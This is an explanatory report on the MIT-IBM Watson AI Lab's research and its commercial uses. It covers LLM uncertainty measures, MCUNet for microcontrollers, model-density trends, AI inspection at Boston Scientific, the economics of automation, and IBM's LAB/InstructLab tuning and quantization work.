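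The main score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On every task, the new measure's average score was higher than self-inconsistency's, by up to 0.15. With the French company Mistral's model, it averaged 0.72, against 0.64 for the best of the other methods. The biggest gains were on tasks with one correct answer. When there are many good answers, as in summarising an article, models can disagree without any being wrong.

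The practical benefit is smaller than these scores suggest. When the researchers let the models skip the 20% of questions with the highest uncertainty, the new measure improved accuracy on eight of the ten tasks, by at most 3 points. It lowered accuracy slightly on mathematics and by 2 points on a test of common misconceptions. The team also tested two larger commercial models, both now well behind the best, on a set of factual questions. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

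The method also can't detect a mistake that all the models share, which is a concern because companies train on much of the same text. Checking one model also requires running several. MIT News reported that the new measure often needed fewer queries in total than the old one, which would offset some of the extra computation.

Trusted AI was one of the themes on the lab's 2021–22 map, and the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's news page lists other work that fits that theme. It includes research on how machine learning can worsen inequities in medical diagnosis, a chip that protects data on smartphones, and realistic artificial data that don't reveal personal information. Other projects taught people when to work with an AI assistant, reduced toxic answers from chatbots, and automated part of explaining what happens inside a model.

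When Cox discussed risk in his 2026 interview with IBM Research, he talked mostly about reliability, the concern behind Mellea. As an example of a remedy, he described a function that a program can call to check whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning a plausible invention, before a customer sees it. The interview did not cover catastrophic risk or people losing control of AI.

### Image recognition on a five-dollar chip

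Microcontrollers are the small, cheap chips inside household appliances and sensors. A popular one has one megabyte of storage, which holds a network's weights, and 320 kilobytes of working memory, which holds the intermediate results while the network runs. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, needs more than five times that much working memory even when compressed.

*MCUNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) made image recognition fit on microcontrollers by designing the network together with the software that runs it. John Cohn and Chuang Gan of the lab were co-authors. Engineers normally take the software as given and look for a network that fits, or take the network as given and tune the software. Each choice limits the other, because software that wastes memory rules out networks that would otherwise fit.

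The search for a network started with 12 picture sizes and 9 network widths, which gave 108 combinations. Each combination contained about 3 × 10²⁵ possible networks, far too many to train, so the researchers drew 1,000 at random from each, discarded those that needed too much memory, and calculated how much computation the rest performed. They chose the combination with the highest average computation, because similar networks are usually more accurate when they perform more of it. They then trained one large network that contained all the remaining candidates as parts, and repeatedly selected and varied the best of them.

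For every candidate, the software, called TinyEngine, worked out the best memory schedule, a plan for which results to keep and when to overwrite them. For example, some layers process each channel of a picture separately. Ordinary software keeps all the inputs until it has written all the outputs, so a layer with 100 channels needs room for 200. TinyEngine writes each output over an input it has finished with, so it needs room for only 101. It also prepares code for one particular network in advance, so the chip doesn't have to store a general-purpose interpreter.

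The researchers used ImageNet to measure what each half contributed on the 320-kilobyte chip. CMSIS-NN is an existing software library for such chips, and the first two networks are existing designs that the researchers shrank to fit.

| Network | With CMSIS-NN | With TinyEngine |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 35.2% | 47.4% |
| ProxylessNAS | 49.5% | 56.4% |
| MCUNet's own network | 55.5% | 61.8% |

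Better software alone raised MobileNetV2's accuracy by 12 points, and the new network alone was 20 points more accurate than MobileNetV2. Together they reached 61.8 percent. MCUNet's best-known figure, a record 70.7 percent, comes from a larger chip with 512 kilobytes of working memory and two megabytes of storage.

Accuracy fell to 40.5 percent when the small chip had to process ten pictures a second. The ObjectNet results suggest it would be lower still in a real home, where a camera would see many things from angles that are rare in ImageNet. But many devices have easier jobs, such as detecting whether a person is in the room. On that task MCUNet was more than twice as fast as the previous best system.

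The lab has since worked on making language models more efficient too. In February 2026, according to MIT EECS, researchers found a way to double training speed without losing accuracy by using computing time that would otherwise be idle. This lowers the cost of making a model, but users mostly pay for running it. Across the industry, the price of generating text at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Likely reasons include smaller models, better chips and competition.

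### Ten times smaller, a year later

Cox told IBM Research in 2026 that a company can match today's large language model a year later with one a tenth of the size. He gave the example of tasks that once took a model with 70 billion parameters and now take one with 7 billion, and compared the trend to Moore's Law for chips. He said competing to have the largest model eventually becomes "foolish", because winning is expensive and cheaper models soon catch up.

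Cox has an interest in this conclusion because he leads IBM's research on language models, and IBM promotes small, open models to businesses. If customers believed that only the largest models were worth using, IBM would find it harder to sell its own. His claim therefore needs support from outside the company.

The rate he gave does have such support. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined the density of a large language model (LLM) as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same test scores. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase a year. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes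 "Densing Law"* gives a later doubling time of 3.5 months for the period up to April 2025, or about elevenfold a year. Both rates are slightly higher than Cox's tenfold.

Half of these researchers worked at ModelBest, a company that develops small models, so they weren't neutral either. They also used only five well-known tests, mainly of reasoning, mathematics and coding, and developers can train a model to do well on tests they know.

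Facts are a more serious exception. A model can learn to reason better, but it cannot work out the year an obscure museum opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, starts from estimates that a network stores 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold at most 1.75 gigabytes of facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions about obscure facts and tested 100 open models with known release dates. If knowledge followed the Densing Law, scores for models of a given size should have risen by about 15 points a year, but they rose by less than 2, an increase that could be due to chance.

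Li accepts that skills such as reasoning fit into ever smaller models. So Cox's rule probably holds for tasks that depend on skill, but not for those that depend on remembering rare facts. A business can partly make up for this by giving a small model documents to consult. Without documents, it is more likely to need the kind of check that Hamidieh and colleagues designed.

Epoch AI studied how long large models keep their lead and found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. This is good evidence for Cox's view, although Epoch warned that the delay may be longer in real use because developers often tune small models for particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar effect among open models of all sizes. They were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months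 behind on private ones, whose questions developers could not have seen.

More recent comparisons mostly measure open models, which are not necessarily small. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open models four months behind closed ones since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. One of the strongest open models, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A model that size needs a data centre, so it shows that competitors can catch up by building huge models, which is the opposite of what Cox advised. The leading companies also keep the sizes of their closed models secret, so outsiders can't check whether the tenfold ratio holds for those models.

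The companies with the largest models keep improving them while others catch up. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index that combines several hard tests. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, as good as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. Each lead was brief, as Cox said, but there was still a leader. A model with last year's ability at a tenth of the size is good value for a company that wants to sort invoices, but a company that needs the best available model for programming or mathematics may find a few months' lead worth paying for repeatedly.

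## What reached companies and IBM's products

The lab's research reached businesses mainly through member companies, which brought in problems from their factories and warehouses, and through IBM, which built some of the results into its own software. The lab published much more about the research than about what happened to it afterwards, so some cases are far easier to check than others.

### Inspecting parts at Boston Scientific

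In the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's 2021–22 annual report, the directors described a member company that wanted to use computer vision to inspect its products for quality. Conventional methods would have required training hundreds of separate models, one for each product line, which would have cost more than the automation saved. The directors didn't name the company, but it was almost certainly Boston Scientific. MIT listed a May 2021 presentation by the lab and the firm on using transfer learning for AI inspection in manufacturing.

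Transfer learning reuses what a model has learned on one task to shorten its training on another. A network that can find scratches on one kind of catheter, for example, already responds to edges, glare and surface texture, so it needs fewer labelled pictures to learn the next kind. The lab's technique used correlations between product lines to transfer a model from one to another. The research prototype needed 70 percent less training data, and the company was piloting the system on a production line after 16 months.

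The directors wrote that the technique was also more accurate than traditional methods, but they gave no error rates, not even how many faulty parts get through, which matters most for medical devices. The lab also did not publish how much the pilot saved.

Boston Scientific does use AI for inspection. According to Medical Design Sourcing's *Artificial intelligence what medtech's top influencers think*, its chief executive, Mike Mahoney, told an industry conference that the company had "a zillion microscopes looking at every little product" and was using AI for work that had relied on the human eye. Wespi, one of its data scientists, discussed the problems of using AI inspection in a regulated industry in *Lessons Learned in Deploying AI in Manufacturing*, including whether to make or buy the models. These accounts confirm that the company adopted the general approach, but not that its factories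 run the lab's version.

According to the lab's final count on its MIT page, member companies put 54 innovations to use. The inspection system is probably one of them, but the lab didn't list them. It also didn't define "put to use", so a month's trial on one production line may count the same as a system that a company depends on every day.

In one case study from the annual reports, a member got supply forecasts that were 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate for a pilot group of products. The directors predicted that a full-scale version would save more than $20 million a year. In another, a project measured blood vessels in ultrasound images to help doctors choose the right size of stent. The error was within 0.25 millimetres in 66 percent of normal frames and within 0.75 millimetres in 90 percent. The directors wrote that a fraction of a millimetre can determine whether such a procedure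 succeeds, so the third of frames with errors above 0.25 millimetres would still need a doctor's attention.

The lab focused on health care early on partly because IBM Watson Health had its headquarters nearby. In 2022, IBM sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, and it became a separate company, Merative. The lab's focus on health care continued after the sale.

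### Which tasks are worth automating

Boston Scientific's original problem was that a system could work and still cost more than it saved. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimates how common this problem is across the American economy. The lab funded the study, which fits its early interest in shared prosperity. The lab's *2020-2021 Annual Report* (2022) mentions a project called "Economically Attractive AI", probably an earlier stage of the same work.

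Earlier studies had mostly asked whether AI might be able to do a task. Svanberg and colleagues asked whether a firm would save money by using it:

1. They searched a US government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and picked out 420 that computer vision might do, such as checking products for defects.
2. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be to keep the job.
3. They estimated the cost of an AI system with that accuracy over five years, including engineering, data and computing.
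4. They compared this with what firms of different sizes pay people for the same work over the same five years.

Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6 percent of their work, so automating the checks would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or $14,400 a year. Over five years, the savings would be worth about $65,000, with later years discounted at 5 percent a year.

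In the study, engineering costs $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. With the same discounting, the total is about $2.87 million before any spending on data or computing, so the bakery would pay 44 times what it saved. A firm would need about 220 bakers for the savings to cover the engineering. Under the study's cheapest assumptions, with free data, free computing and a small team, the cost falls to about $723,000, which is still too much for a firm with fewer than about 55 bakers.

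Svanberg and colleagues found that, at the costs they used in 2024, firms could profitably automate only 23 percent of vision work, measured by what they pay people to do it. Vision tasks made up 1.6 percent of pay in US businesses outside farming, so the work worth automating accounted for about 0.4 percent of all pay in those businesses. Under the lowest cost assumptions, the share of vision work worth automating rose from 23 to 49 percent. If one system did each task for the whole country, the share would be 88 percent.

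The engineering costs are the weakest part of the estimate. They come from a single case study of a project that predicted time series, not images. About 40 percent of the tasks also needed accuracy above 95 percent, which was outside the range of the data behind the cost formula. When the researchers varied their assumptions one at a time, the estimate never rose above 33 percent, even with engineering costs cut by four-fifths. The exact figure is uncertain, but the conclusion that most firms were too small to build their own systems seems sound.

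Since then, language models have come to do much of the programming, which lowers the largest cost in the bakery example, but by the study's own test, cheaper engineering is not enough on its own. General-purpose models that accept pictures probably matter more, because one developer can spread the cost over millions of customers, which is close to the arrangement that gave 88 percent. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such models would fully replace specialised ones, because companies keep much of the necessary data private. They gave the example of a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. This objection is weaker now that a general model can compare a photograph with a catalogue the company supplies, although somebody still has to install the cameras and check the results.

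Four of the five researchers returned to the question in March 2026 with *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which modeled firms that could automate part of a task. Near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy, so the cheapest option is often to automate some of the work and leave the rest to people. The researchers estimated that about 11 percent of pay for vision tasks was worth automating within single firms, mostly through partial automation. The drop from the earlier estimate of 23 percent does not show a trend, because the two models measure different things.

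In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, two of the researchers argued that the same economics should apply to language models, which also cost money to adapt to each business. They recommended retraining programmes for workers whose tasks were already cheap to automate. The study is more credible because IBM sells AI and had little to gain from a finding that most firms should not build it. IBM had more to gain from the finding that shared services are much more economical.

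### The shift to foundation models

Language models became the main way the lab's research reached IBM's products. In 2021–22, foundation models were one theme among more than twenty. The directors featured eight projects that year, on subjects such as artificial synapses and robots that teach one another skills, and none of the descriptions mentioned foundation or language models. In the lab's 2022–23 report, after what the directors called a pivot, four of the 11 featured projects were about generative or foundation models. A year later, nine of 11 studied or used such models. The directors chose which projects to feature, so the full portfolio probably changed less than the featured projects did.

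The 2022–23 projects included a system that used a language model from watsonx, IBM's AI platform for businesses, to write commentary for sports videos. The system appeared at the Wimbledon tennis tournament in 2023. The 2023–24 annual report had a section called "Watsonx Impact", on what the lab's researchers were contributing to IBM's Granite models.

### How LAB trains a chatbot

The best-documented contribution is a method for alignment tuning, the further training that makes a language model follow instructions. In *LAB* (Large-scale Alignment for chatBots, 2024), Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and four colleagues, including Cox, set out to do this without paying people to write most of the examples. Meta had used tens of thousands of human-written examples and about a million human comparisons of answers for its Llama 2 models. Many smaller developers had GPT-4 write examples for them, but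 companies like OpenAI typically forbid customers to use a model's output to improve competing models. That restriction was a serious obstacle for IBM, which wanted to sell the result.

LAB starts with a tree of things the model should learn, which has three main branches:

- **Knowledge**, sorted by type of document and then by field, such as finance or statistics
- **Foundational skills**, which are mathematics, coding, language and reasoning
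- **Compositional skills**, which combine the other two, such as writing a company-wide email about last quarter's results

Each task is a leaf on the tree, and a person attaches one to three examples to it. A larger "teacher" model then writes many more. The researchers used Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, in four steps:

1. It writes new questions for one leaf at a time.
2. It discards questions that are off-topic, harmful or impossible for a language model to answer.
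3. It answers the rest, with different instructions for creative and factual tasks.
4. It grades each answer from 1 to 3, and the process drops the poor ones.

Working through the leaves separately keeps the examples varied. A teacher given a random mixture of examples tends to produce the kinds of text it already generates most readily, and unusual tasks get little coverage.

For knowledge, the teacher also gets a document. Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to explain its mortgage rules. An employee adds a leaf under finance, attaches the rulebook and writes a few sample questions with answers. The teacher then writes questions and answers from the rulebook and checks each answer against it. This lets the teacher produce training material on a subject that was never in its own training.

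Checking is less reliable without a document, because the same model writes and grades the answers. If it has learned something false, it can repeat the mistake in an answer and then give that answer full marks. Hamidieh and colleagues later compared different companies' models to catch this kind of error.

The new model trains in phases, first on short answers about knowledge and foundational skills, then on longer ones, and finally on the compositional skills. In the later phases, the researchers mix in examples from a store of earlier ones, which they call a replay buffer, because a network that trains only on new material tends to lose what it learned before.

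### Test scores from 2024

Sudalairaj and colleagues generated about 1.2 million examples and used them to train two open models, Mistral-7B and the larger Llama-2-13B. They compared the resulting chatbots with others built on the same two models. In MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations out of ten. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

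| Starting model | Chatbot | Source of examples | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | public data sets | 6.84 | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B-beta | GPT-4 | 7.34 | 61.1% | 34.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Merlinite-7B (LAB) | Mixtral | 7.66 | 64.9% | 44.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-13B-chat | people | 6.65 | 54.6% | 34.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | Orca-2 | GPT-4 | 6.15 | 60.4% | 48.2% |
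| Llama-2-13B | WizardLM-13B | GPT-4 | 7.20 | 54.8% | 43.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | Labradorite-13B (LAB) | Mixtral | 7.23 | 58.9% | 40.1% |

With Mistral-7B, LAB's chatbot had the best score on all three tests. The Llama-2-13B results were mixed. LAB's lead over WizardLM in conversation was tiny, and both chatbots that learned from GPT-4 were better at mathematics.

The researchers also used MMLU and MT-Bench during training to choose which version of the model to keep, which probably raised its scores on both tests. They gave no results for a version without the tree or without the phases, so it's unclear how much each contributed. But the main claim was that a cheap, open teacher could produce results comparable to GPT-4's, and the scores support it, though all of these chatbots are now long out of date.

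### InstructLab and Granite

IBM and Red Hat, the software company it owns, turned LAB into an open-source project called InstructLab in May 2024. Anyone could propose a new leaf for the tree, and companies could use the tools to train a model on their own documents. IBM released a version of its 7-billion-parameter Granite model trained with LAB, and Red Hat included InstructLab and Granite in a commercial product. By October 2025 Red Hat was promoting a more modular toolkit, which it said it had built on InstructLab, with separate libraries for preparing documents, generating examples and training models.

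This is the clearest case of one of the lab's papers leading to a product customers could buy, but it is less clearly a success for the collaboration with MIT. The LAB paper names the lab alongside IBM Research, but none of its six authors was an MIT professor, and the lab's joint projects need one leader from MIT and one from IBM. The lab's 2023–24 report lists InstructLab among the IBM tools that lab teams were using, not among their contributions to IBM.

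### Cox's straight line

In his 2026 interview with IBM Research, Cox said, "You can draw a straight line between our research and the technology" that customers are using. That is true of LAB, at least for the 2024 Granite model.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely, is another example, and MIT's part in it is easy to see. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. However, a few unusually large values make rounding inaccurate. Song Han of MIT and Chuang Gan of the lab worked on two methods to address this, SmoothQuant and AWQ. According to the lab, one application used a quarter of the memory and ran three times as fast with no loss of performance. The lab also said that its methods lowered the cost of using a Granite model to translate Cobol, an old programming language that many banks still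 rely on, into Java.

Nvidia's software for running language models supports both methods, and the independent open-source project vLLM supports AWQ, which is evidence that people outside the lab found them useful. Han also works at Nvidia, so vLLM's support is stronger evidence, because its developers had no such reason to favour the method. This outside support makes the lab's influence on the wider industry easier to confirm than many of its contributions to IBM's own products.

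The only evidence for much of the rest is what IBM and the lab have said. Akash Srivastava, a research manager at the lab and one of LAB's authors, said that work with students had led to techniques for "IBM production offerings", without naming them. The lab also said that IBM, while developing its foundation models, had used a doctoral student's method for adjusting a model's confidence. Both claims are plausible, since the researchers worked for or alongside IBM. But the claims don't show how much the lab improved Granite, and Cox gave no figures for how many customers use the results.

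### What happened to the long-term bets

In the 2020–21 report, the directors said nobody could predict which ideas would succeed, so the lab invested in both near-term and long-term projects. MIT described two large "signature projects" from that year as long-term bets. One aimed to transfer grammatical structure between languages so AI could work in more of the world's 7,000 languages. The other combined deep learning with symbolic programs to produce what its researchers called fluid intelligence.

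Some work on both subjects continued after the pivot. In 2022–23 a student at the lab was developing speech models for languages with no written form, and a team was using neuro-symbolic methods to build an agent that attacks a simulated computer network as a human hacker would. A year later, none of the featured projects was on either subject.

Some of the projects on language and image models were basic research rather than product work. In 2023–24, for example, Kaiming He of MIT and Rogerio Feris of IBM were trying to turn image generators into systems for recognising what is in a picture, work with no obvious customer. Cox said in 2026 that the lab still makes "exploratory and contrarian bets". The reports support this, but they also show that by 2024 most of the featured projects were on the same kind of technology.

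This narrowing could cause the lab to miss useful research. Its work on quantization grew partly out of MCUNet, a project to run image recognition on five-dollar chips. Ji Lin, who worked on both as a student, said that memory was the bottleneck for both the tiny chips and large language models, and that much of the earlier work transferred directly. In 2020, a lab that funded only language models would probably have turned MCUNet down.
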